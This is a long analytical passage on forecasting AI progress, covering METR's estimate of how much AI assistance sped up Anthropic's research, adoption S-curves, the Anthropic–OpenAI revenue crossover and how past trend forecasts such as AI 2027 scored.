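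METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI was running at roughly 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists its researchers and rarely makes fully autonomous contributions.

The causes also seem to have changed during the year. METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web summary of the documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic at the time attributed the upward bend in its scores to advances by human researchers. A single slope fitted to the whole period since October 2025 therefore averages over periods when growth had different causes.

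If training compute kept growing at the same rate, all of the acceleration would have to come from algorithmic progress. With the growth rates in the table above, doubling the pace of overall progress would require algorithms to improve 3.1 times as fast as before. METR's low figure, a 1.3-fold acceleration, would require them to improve 1.6 times as fast, and its high figure, a 3-fold acceleration, 5.2 times as fast. The result surprised METR. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, explains that with diminishing returns and progress so dependent on compute, a large acceleration would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

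### How much AI assistance could add

The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes researchers gives a rough idea of how large that increase would have to be. It replaces E in the research equation with E^(1−α)·L^α, where L is research labor and α is about 0.67. If AI suddenly makes every researcher u times as productive, algorithms at first improve u^(αλ) times as fast. λ is uncertain, but the following results set it to 1.

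| Gain in researcher productivity | Speed of algorithmic progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 5.4x | 3.1x | 2.0x |
| 12x | 5.3x | 3.0x |

These gains happen to span METR's range, and some evidence supports the first and last. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that if the code is of the same quality and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported the twelvefold figure in informal Slack polls, about twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

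Infobae reports that METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. Its review of the company's February risk report objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. In METR's own survey (METR, 2026), respondents put the increase in the value of their work from AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026. METR's staff, who knew of earlier findings that people overestimate such gains, gave the lowest answers of any group.

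The calculation is also sensitive to λ. If λ is 0.5, even a twelvefold gain in productivity speeds up overall progress only 1.6-fold. Because Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025, only the gain since then counts toward the acceleration.

In this model, a one-off gain in productivity speeds up algorithmic progress only temporarily, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner and progress drifts back toward its old rate. Keeping overall progress at double the old rate would require effective research labor to grow about 60 times more each year than it did before. If the model is right, extending Anthropic's recent slope for several years would be a mistake even if AI assistance caused all of the acceleration. If ideas get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes, the gains could last much longer. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next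 12 months, but it isn't confident in that finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

### The dispute over the estimate

METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

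The redactions weaken some claims more than others. METR published its estimate from AECI with an interval, and Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of its own. The 80% attributed to AI has much less public support. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as thezvi points out, so bias toward a dramatic result seems unlikely.

Anthropic's public statements were, if anything, more cautious than its internal ones. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*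 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The ratio also depends on the earlier growth rate, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Catching up could distort the ratio in either direction. If Anthropic was closing a gap before October 2025, that raised its earlier growth rate, and the true acceleration is larger than measured. If it did most of its catching up afterward, part of the recent growth will disappear as the gap closes. Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record in November 2025, so Anthropic was somewhat behind at that point.

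METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters more than the published interval suggests.

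Another objection is that AECI consists of tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. METR's *Notes* summarize an experiment in which maintainers of software projects judged code that recent AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automated tests, so benchmark scores overstate ability. This overstatement would affect the growth rate only if the rejected share changed over time. METR also gives a reason to think AECI could understate growth, since it has sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects.

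Anthropic's other inputs also grew quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that leaves compute for experiments, which drives algorithmic progress in Whitfill and colleagues' model. Anthropic's total compute spending more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. Much of that probably went to serving customers, but if compute for experiments also grew faster, it could explain some of the acceleration. METR had data on headcount and compute and still credited AI with most of the gain, but the public can't repeat that calculation.

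### Released and unreleased models

Adding unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.9, but thezvi argues that these models rule out the view that progress made a single jump with Claude Mythos.

METR calls three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Adding such models makes a series more current, but a forecaster has to date every model by the same event, either the end of training or release. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points a year and releases each model three months after training ends. It releases one model in June and finishes training the next in October. Training of the two ended seven months apart, so the new model is 5.8 points better. If the forecaster dates the first by its release and the second by the end of training,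 the gain appears to take only four months, and growth appears to rise from 10 to 17.5 points a year.

Scores for the newest models are also the least certain. According to the web summary of the Mythos Preview documentation, most benchmarks were too easy for that model. Anthropic's internal data and the public data have few models and tests in common, so it is hard to put their scores on one scale. The three unreleased models probably have the same problem, and they strongly affect the slope of the series because they come at its end.

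### Can other laboratories expect the same?

Public ECI scores show a much smaller acceleration at the frontier. The record rose from 142.7 points in December 2024 to 154.0 in November 2025, or about 12 points a year. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 points by mid-September 2026, a rate of about 15 points a year, roughly 1.2 times the earlier rate. If the rate had doubled after November, the record would have been about 174.

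These rates depend on a few record-setting models and on different editions of the index, but they make a doubling across the whole frontier unlikely. They don't contradict METR's result for Anthropic, because a laboratory that starts behind the record can improve faster than the record does. The two indices may also measure different things. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while progress at the top of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. AI assistance could have sped up progress on coding more than on mathematics.

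No independent study has had comparable access to OpenAI or Google. OpenAI says it is making strong progress toward an AI researcher by March 2028, but that target doesn't measure its current speed. Naam reads the evidence from OpenAI's internal tasks as pointing to slower growth than METR's chart implies.

Whether other leading laboratories will see the same acceleration depends on its cause. If the cause is general-purpose coding agents, those laboratories have similar tools and should see similar gains. If it is Anthropic's unreleased models or secret methods, they may not. McCandlish's defense of the redactions suggests that Anthropic believes at least part of the explanation would be new to its competitors. A forecaster without inside information would therefore do better to start from METR's 1.4 for all developers than from 1.9. The public record since November suggests that even 1.4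 may be too high for the frontier.

### Pauses and shelved models

Laboratories also paused some training in 2026, and one shelved a planned release. A pause delays every later model but doesn't necessarily change the growth rate once training resumes. If the time horizon doubles every 129 days and all progress stops for 30 days, the horizon will be about 15% shorter at every later date than without the pause. Growth over the year that includes the pause falls from 7.1x to about 6x, then returns to 7.1x in later years. A forecaster who fits a line to only the last few months could mistake the pause for a lasting slowdown.

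One correction is to leave the paused days out of the time axis:

log₂ h = a + b·(t − P(t))

where P(t) is the number of days lost to pauses up to date t. This assumes that all progress stops, which makes it an upper limit on the effect. If researchers keep running experiments and the company keeps installing chips, the next training run will start with better algorithms and more compute, and may recover some of the lost time.

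A shelved model leaves a gap in the public record even though the laboratory still has the model. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every four months, each 5 points better than the last, and shelves one of them. Its public record stays flat for eight months and then jumps by 10 points. A forecast made during the flat period will be too low, and one based on growth from partway through the flat period to the jump will be too high. The long-run slope is unaffected as long as the next model comes out on schedule. But if laboratories shelve models because of what they can do, the missing models are likely to be among the most capable.

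Longer delays before release can hide an acceleration without any model being shelved. If d is the delay between the end of training and release, the public record at any date shows what the laboratory could do d earlier, and

public slope = internal slope × (1 − d′)

where d′ is the rate at which the delay is growing. If the delay rises from one month to four over a year, d′ is 0.25 and the public record grows at three-quarters of the internal rate. When the delay stops growing, the public slope returns to the internal one, but the record stays four months behind.

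The delay would have to grow by six months every year to hide a full doubling of the internal rate. Model 2 was still unreleased in early November, at least three months after its training ended, while Mythos Preview was announced about six weeks after staff got access to it. This suggests that delays have lengthened, but the comparison is unreliable because the two periods start at different stages and Anthropic may never have intended to release Model 2.

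In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it, The Indian Express reports. If the companies act on it in a coordinated slowdown, the growth rate will fall, and leaving out paused days will not correct the forecast as it would after a pause.

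## Adoption and revenue

The share of firms or people that use AI can't exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow. Extending a rising straight line on a logarithmic chart would eventually put the share above that limit. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-curve, which Ge and colleagues applied to time horizons, and have to estimate where it will level off.

### S-curves and their ceilings

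The simplest S-curve is the logistic:

N = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N is the number or share of adopters at time t, M is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date at which adoption reaches half its ceiling. Growth at any moment is r·(1 − N/M). When adoption is at a tenth of its ceiling, growth has therefore fallen by only a tenth, which is easy to miss in survey data. Long before t₀, the formula is approximately

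N ≈ M·e^(−r·t₀)·e^(rt)

Early data can determine the growth rate r and the product M·e^(−r·t₀), but not the ceiling M separately from the midpoint t₀. A high ceiling with a late midpoint gives nearly the same early curve as a low ceiling with an early midpoint. The table compares two invented logistic curves, with ceilings of 25% and 80%, with simple doubling. All three start at 1% of firms.

| Year | Ceiling of 25% (r = 0.80) | Ceiling of 80% (r = 0.74) | Doubling every year |
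|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 8.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 15.7 | 16 |
| 6 | 20.9 | 41.4 | 64 |
| 8 | 24.0 | 66.0 | impossible |

The columns stay within half a percentage point of each other for three years, even though the first curve is almost a third of the way to its ceiling by then. At 8% adoption, a random survey of 1,000 firms has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the curves.

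Marketing researchers more often use the Bass model, which Frank Bass published in 1969. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

dF/dt = (p + q·F)·(1 − F)

The coefficient p represents adoption by people who act on their own or because of advertising, and q represents adoption by people who copy earlier adopters. When p is zero, the curve is logistic. The number of adopters is M·F, so the forecaster still has to estimate the ceiling, M.

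Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, showed that the usual way of fitting the Bass model tends to underestimate the ceiling. In published studies, the estimated ceiling was often close to the last observed value. They refitted the model for 12 innovations as more data came in. On average, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5% and lowered the imitation coefficient, q, by about 10%. They found the same pattern in simulated data that followed the Bass model apart from noise, so the choice of curve did not cause it. A short, noisy series contains too little information to estimate the model's three parameters reliably. Under conditions typical of marketing, the estimated ceiling can be 20% too low and q 30% too high.

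### Firms and the Census question

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until the autumn of 2025, it asked about use in producing goods or services, and about 10% of firms said yes. In November 2025, it began asking about use in any business function, and about 18% said yes. By July 2026, the share was 22%.

Three-quarters of the apparent growth in adoption when the two series are joined comes from the new wording. The joined series more than doubles in less than a year, but the change in wording accounts for the rise from 10% to 18%, which is 0.85 doublings. The real growth, from 18% to 22%, is only 0.29 doublings. On the new question alone, adoption grew about 1.35x a year. The Bureau's change had a larger effect than METR's new task suite had on the horizon of GPT-5, and a breakpoint search would find it just as easily.

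The new series is too short to reveal a ceiling. Logistic curves with ceilings of 100% and 40% both pass through 18% and 22%. For July 2027, the first curve gives 29% and the second 28%, a difference that sampling error and seasonal variation could hide. For July 2030, they give 56% and 37%.

### ChatGPT's late billion

User counts are less affected by wording, and ChatGPT's growth has clearly slowed. OpenAI reported 400 million weekly users in February 2025 and 800 million that October, doubling in seven and a half months. At that rate, ChatGPT would have reached a billion in mid-December, in line with OpenAI's goal for the end of the year. It had 900 million in late February 2026.

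ChatGPT has since passed a billion weekly users. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 growth rate, it would have had about 2.7 billion. Growth may have slowed this much because ChatGPT was running out of easily reached users or because people went to competitors, but one product's user count isn't enough to separate these explanations.

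### Forecasting a later adopter

A country where adoption has just begun has too little data to fit its own S-curve. Marketing researchers deal with this by fitting Bass curves to many countries at once. Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989), in *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, made p and q depend on characteristics of each country, such as how mobile its people are. Researchers can then use those characteristics to estimate a curve for a country with no sales. As the country's own data arrive, the estimate shifts toward them, as in the partial pooling described earlier.

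Talukdar, Sudhir and Ainslie (2002), in *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries*, studied six products in 31 countries. The average adoption ceiling was 52% of the population in developed countries and 17% in developing ones. A country's history with other products was more useful for predicting its ceiling, while the same product's history in other countries was more useful for predicting p and q, which determine the speed of adoption. A forecaster could therefore estimate the speed of AI adoption in a late-adopting country from earlier adopters, but should estimate the ceiling from the late adopter's own history with products such as smartphones or cloud software.

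Two countries with the same growth rate can have different levels of adoption if their ceilings differ. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, which are typical values in published studies, a third of eventual adopters have adopted after five years. That is 17% of the population in a country with a ceiling of 52%, and under 6% in one with a ceiling of 17%. Adoption then grows 1.33x over the next year in both countries, so a forecaster could correctly apply the first country's growth factor to the second, but applying its adoption level would give an estimate three times too high.

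European data show something similar. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes the percentage of firms with at least ten employees that use AI.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15.2 | 27.6 | 42.0 | 2.8x |
| Finland | 15.1 | 24.4 | 37.8 | 2.5x |
| EU average | 8.0 | 13.5 | 20.0 | 2.5x |
| Poland | 3.7 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 2.3x |
| Romania | 1.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 3.5x |

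Applying Denmark's growth factor to the 2023 figures for Poland and Romania predicts adoption of 10.2% and 4.1% in 2025. The first is about a fifth too high and the second about a fifth too low, which is fairly close for countries that started so far behind. Yet the gap between Denmark and Romania widened from 14 to 37 percentage points. The late countries are roughly keeping up when measured by ratios, but falling further behind in percentage points. The ratios can't stay constant once adoption in Denmark nears its ceiling.

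It is harder to say whether the late countries are following Denmark's path with a lag. Eurostat's figure for Denmark was already 24% in 2021 and fell to 15% in 2023. A change in how firms understood or answered the question seems more likely than a third of the firms using AI giving it up. Either way, the early part of Denmark's path, which Romania would have to follow, isn't known.

Microsoft measures AI use among people of working age, partly from data its own products collect. In *Global AI Adoption in 2025*, published in January 2026, it reported that use rose from 22.9% to 24.7% in the Global North between the first and second halves of 2025, and from 13.1% to 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft described this as a widening divide. The gap grew by almost a percentage point, though in relative terms use grew by about 8% in both groups. South Korea's rate rose much faster, from 25.9%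 to 30.7%, which could not have been predicted from data on countries that adopted AI earlier. Microsoft attributed the rise to government policy, models that had become better at Korean, and a popular image feature.

AI use per person seems to be converging across US states. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks use of its Claude models, found in January 2026 that use per person had grown faster in states where it was low. At that pace, the states would reach equal use per person in two to five years. Anthropic found no such convergence among countries. The estimate for the states comes from only two snapshots, in August and November 2025, and the index covers only Claude. If users in low-use states were switching to Claude from ChatGPT, the index would show convergence even if overall AI use was not converging.

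### The forecast that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI

Revenue depends on how many customers use AI, how much they use it and what they pay. It has no ceiling that is useful for forecasting. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that if the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled every year, it would reach the size of the world economy in about six years. The paper calls this extrapolation very naive, but it sets an outer limit.

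In February 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast that tests how well revenue slopes carry forward at two companies. It took each company's annualized revenue from the point at which it first reported $1 billion and fitted a simple exponential. OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4x a year (90% interval 3.3x to 3.6x) and Anthropic's 10x (8x to 12x). If OpenAI is ahead by a factor L, the time in years until the lines cross is

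ln L / ln(g_A / g_O)

where g_A and g_O are the growth factors of Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI's lines crossed in August 2026 at about $43 billion, which implies that OpenAI led by a factor of 1.7 in February. The 90% interval for the crossover ran from February 2026 to April 2027. Epoch AI warned that it covered only statistical noise and was not a full forecast.

Epoch AI also tried a fit with a breakpoint, which placed the break in July 2025, put Anthropic's growth after that at 7x a year, and moved the crossover to December 2026. This version scored moderately better on BIC, with a likelihood ratio of 7 to 1, because Anthropic's growth slowed during 2025. Its run rate rose from $1 billion to $5 billion in the first seven months of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub*, and to $9 billion by the end of the year. The first rise is equivalent to 16x a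 year and the second to 4x.

The table below compares the simple trends with later reports, in billions of dollars. The trend values are calculated backward and forward from the projected crossover, which is assumed to be in mid-August.

| 2026 | OpenAI, trend | OpenAI, reported | Anthropic, trend | Anthropic, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of January | 20 | 21 | 10 | 9 |
| Start of March | 25 | over 25 | 15 | 19 |
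| Early April | 28 | | 19 | over 30 |
| August | 43 | over 40 | 43 | 65 (end of July) |
| End of November | 61 | 50 | 84 | |

The Information reported the figures for March and April and concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed OpenAI. The crossover therefore came four or five months before the central forecast, near the early end of the interval but still inside it, and at around $30 billion instead of $43 billion.

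OpenAI's trend was almost exactly right until August. The error came from Anthropic, whose run rate more than tripled in the first quarter, a pace of over 80x a year. You and Bye suggest that coding agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to bring in a new group of paying uses, much as ChatGPT had in 2022. On their account, growth may consist of several stacked S-curves. The breakpoint fit picked up one of them flattening but could not detect the next. It did worse than the single line, even though it had a better BIC.

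The companies' own plans were lower than either trend. Epoch AI cites reports that OpenAI had budgeted for growth of about 2.2x in 2026 and that Anthropic projected 4x or less. In mid-December 2025, Anthropic expected a run rate of $32 billion by the end of 2026, with a conservative goal of $28 billion, which it passed by April. Companies may plan cautiously on purpose, because missing a target is worse for them than beating it. OpenAI's 2026 revenue will probably fall between its plan and the trend. If it earns about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, as its November run rate implies, its revenue for the year will be around $35 billion, or 2.7 times that of 2025.

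### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys access to Claude from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and the provider's fee as a cost. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that the fees appear under sales and marketing. OpenAI records only its own share of such sales as revenue. The same customer spending through a cloud provider therefore adds more to revenue at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

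Anthropic's listing documents allow an estimate of the effect. Cloud partners brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Fees to cloud and other sales partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier, when the fees were very small. Subtracting this increase from revenue of $16.3 billion lowers revenue by about 17%.

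The documents also replace leaked run rates with Anthropic's booked revenue. Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and added third-quarter results on 2 November in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US rules require the annual accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but quarterly figures may be unaudited. OpenAI has published no accounts. Its audited revenue for 2025 leaked to the press, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and its quarterly figures come from unnamed sources. The table is in billions of dollars, and its third column applies the 17% reduction to each quarter.

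| | Anthropic, as filed | Anthropic, less partner fees | OpenAI, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | | 13.07 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 9.6 | about 6.7 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 14.1 | 10 |

In the OpenAI column, the first-quarter figure is from The Information, as relayed by Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* gives the third-quarter figure and the growth rate used to calculate the second. Anthropic passed OpenAI between the first and second quarters whether or not the fees are subtracted. If growth was steady between those quarters, subtracting them delays the crossover by only about three weeks, because Anthropic was growing so much faster. The accounting difference has more effect on the size of Anthropic's lead, and it can't be removed completely because OpenAI's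 contracts with cloud providers have different terms. Excluding all of Anthropic's cloud sales overcorrects, but it would put Anthropic behind OpenAI in all three quarters, by more than half in the first and by about a tenth in the other two.

Deducting cloud partners' fees lowers Anthropic's revenue growth rate only slightly. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, or growth of 9.4x and then 11.9x. The partners' share of sales rose from 11% in 2023 to 47% in 2025 (the 2025 figure is from ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*). If the partners always kept about a third of what they sold, revenue grew 9.9x a year after fees, compared with 10.6x before. Epoch AI's estimate of 10x, based on press reports, was close to what the annual accounts later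 showed.

The filing also supports one of the leaked run rates, the $65 billion reported for the end of July. Third-quarter revenue of $17 billion is equivalent to an average annual rate of $68 billion, centered on mid-August. At that quarter's growth rate, the run rate at the end of July would have been about $64 billion.

Reports about OpenAI are less consistent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September. But *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, in Hindustan Times, put it at $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Revenue of $10 billion in a quarter with 50% growth implies a run rate of about $49 billion at the end of the quarter. The lower figure is therefore far more plausible on OpenAI's usual definition, which combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection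 of recent usage. The higher figure may count something else, such as signed contracts. If so, the apparent drop of nearly a third in two months comes from combining two different measures.

### Growth after the crossover

Anthropic's revenue growth fell sharply in the third quarter to about OpenAI's rate, consistent with Todd's suggestion that Anthropic would slow down after catching up. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 132% in the first quarter and 144% in the second. In the third quarter, it grew 47% and OpenAI's grew nearly 50%, both equivalent to just under 5x a year.

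Other causes could have produced the same slowdown. Anthropic says demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. A chip shortage can slow revenue growth, as weak demand can, but the shortage ends when new data centers open. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the quarter's revenue growth. Without them, growth would have been about 52%.

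An S-curve fitted to these quarters would repeat the error that Van den Bulte and Lilien described. A logistic curve has three unknowns, so exactly one passes through the first three quarters of 2026. Its ceiling is $19.5 billion a quarter, only 15% above the latest value. The same method gives no ceiling for the three quarters ending in the second quarter of 2026, because growth was still speeding up.

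Anthropic also shows little sign of running out of ways to sell more to existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning existing customers spent nine times as much as a year before. Total revenue over 12 months grew about 13-fold. If the two figures cover the same period, roughly 70% of revenue came from customers who were already paying a year earlier. A model that counts only adopters would miss most of this growth. Concentration is a risk, however, because five customers account for about a quarter of revenue and any of them could cut back.

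Combining the two companies removes the effect of customers who switch between them. You and Bye report that their joint run rate grew 3.1x in 2024 and 4.7x in 2025, then from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, a pace of 7.5x a year. They add that growth may have been slowing within 2026, though the dates and amounts are too uncertain to be sure. Quarterly figures also suggest a slowdown. Joint revenue rose about 75% in the second quarter and 48% in the third, and OpenAI's run rate has been flat since. The Hindustan Times attributes the stall largely to a weak reception for GPT-6.2. One disappointing model can evidently hold back a laboratory's revenue for months, so two flat months are weak evidence of a ceiling.

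The available data show how far China's AI firms trail American ones in revenue, but not their growth rate. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. Based on the two American companies' August run rate, that is roughly $10 billion a year, a level they passed in the spring of 2025. This lag of about 16 months is more than twice the average lag in capability. If it stays constant, the Chinese firms will reach $30 billion a year around May 2027. To do so, they would have to repeat growth that American companies owed partly to coding agents and to customers willing to pay for them.

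## How past extrapolations turned out

The revenue crossover tested only one forecast. Judging trend forecasts more generally requires knowing how large their errors were, how often their intervals contained the outcome, and whether they beat simpler forecasts.

### Scoring a forecast

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the natural measure of error is

error = log₂(outcome / forecast)

which counts doublings. If the outcome is 10 hours, forecasts of 5 and 20 hours are equally wrong. Multiplying the error by the forecast's doubling time converts it into months, showing how far ahead of the forecast or behind it the quantity was.

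In March 2025, METR's original time-horizon paper reported that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. It projected from this trend that AI could do a month's worth of software development by 2032, according to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released a little over 11 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

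| Forecast for Opus 4.6, starting from one hour | Hours | Error (doublings) | Ahead of forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 3.58 | |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.1 | 1.96 | 14 months |
| Doubling every four months | 7.2 | 0.74 | 3 months |

The four-month rate was already available to forecasters, because METR had identified a possible speed-up to that rate in 2024, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes. A skill score compares a forecast with a baseline:

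skill = 1 − |error| / |baseline error|

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast that only matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse forecast scores below 0. The seven-month line scores 0.45 against a baseline of no change, and the four-month line scores 0.62 with the seven-month line as the baseline.

The outcome is also uncertain, with METR's interval running from 5 to 66 hours. The seven-month forecast of 3.1 hours is too low anywhere in that range, but the four-month forecast could have been too low or too high.

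Intervals are harder to score because a single outcome says little about them. Even ten outcomes are few. A forecaster whose 90% intervals are exactly right will still see three or more of ten outcomes fall outside them 7% of the time. Very wide intervals also contain nearly every outcome without being useful. The interval score therefore charges for width as well as for misses:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) · miss

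Here l and u are the logarithms of the interval's ends, and α is the probability that the outcome falls outside the interval. The miss is the distance from the outcome to the nearer end, or zero if the outcome is inside. Lower scores are better.

The two lines fitted earlier to seven time horizons show how this works. For late November 2026, the straight line gave a 95% interval of 3 to 350 hours, and the broken line gave 19 to 800 hours. If the outcome is 40 hours, both intervals contain it, so their scores are their widths, 6.8 and 5.4 doublings. The broken line gets the better, lower score even though its central forecast of 124 hours would be three times too high and the straight line's 33 hours would be nearly right. But narrow intervals risk a penalty for missing the outcome. If the outcome were 15 hours, the broken line's interval would miss it by a third of a doubling, and the penalty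 would raise its score to 19.

Few AI forecasts have been scored in this way. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without resolved forecasts nobody can tell how reliable a forecaster's probabilities are.

### A backtest from September 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes one of the few published backtests of a capability trend. The paper estimated the capability of 179 models from 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks, using the method behind ECI but a different scale. It then extended the linear trend in the best models' capability as of the start of September 2024 and compared it with the following year's results. The line slightly underestimated progress. The researchers chose that date, which they called "maximally pessimistic", because every model that advanced the frontier afterwards was a reasoning model. The error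 should be smaller in years when no new method arrives.

"Slightly" may be an understatement. The paper's scores allow a rough reconstruction of the forecast, starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.55 over the whole period, and a forecaster in September 2024 would probably have estimated a rate between the two.

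| Yearly growth | Forecast for August 2025 | GPT-5's score | GPT-5 ahead of forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.352 | 2.21 | 2.65 | 15 months |
| 0.55 | 2.43 | 2.65 | 5 months |

The apparent size of this error also depends on the scale. The paper relates its capability scores to METR's time horizons, and by that conversion the two forecasts are too low by factors of about 5 and 2. A forum post, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, notes that progress looks steady on a chart of ECI and explosive on a chart of time horizons. If time horizons in hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview, which alarmed many readers of METR's chart, was not far off the ECI trend.

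The paper also forecast in late 2025 that capability would keep growing by 0.55 units a year. This is roughly 13 to 16 points a year on the ECI scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet anchors the conversion. Adding that growth to GPT-5's 150 points gives 164 to 167 points for September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The method's predictions were 5 to 15 months behind actual capability when reasoning models arrived, but within about two months of it in the following year. OpenAI's internal data suggest slightly faster growth, with its own version of the index rising 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

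### AI 2027 and the experts

AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, assumed that progress would accelerate as AI took over more of its own development. Its authors later graded their predictions for 2025 and put actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. A later grading put it nearer 75%. If either ratio applied to the whole scenario, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029 or late 2028, respectively. However, the grades cover only the scenario's early years, so they can't show whether the predicted acceleration will occur.

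In August 2025, an outside assessment by the forum user tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, was harsher. It compared the scenario's predictions with GPT-5's results. The best score on SWE-bench, a bug-fixing benchmark, was about 64% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85% by the end of August. The best score had risen to 75%, about half of the predicted gain. GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success was 25 minutes, while the scenario's "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last, predicted 4 hours by the end of the year. tdko considered this strong evidence against the curve and could not see how any model would reach 4 hours in 2025.

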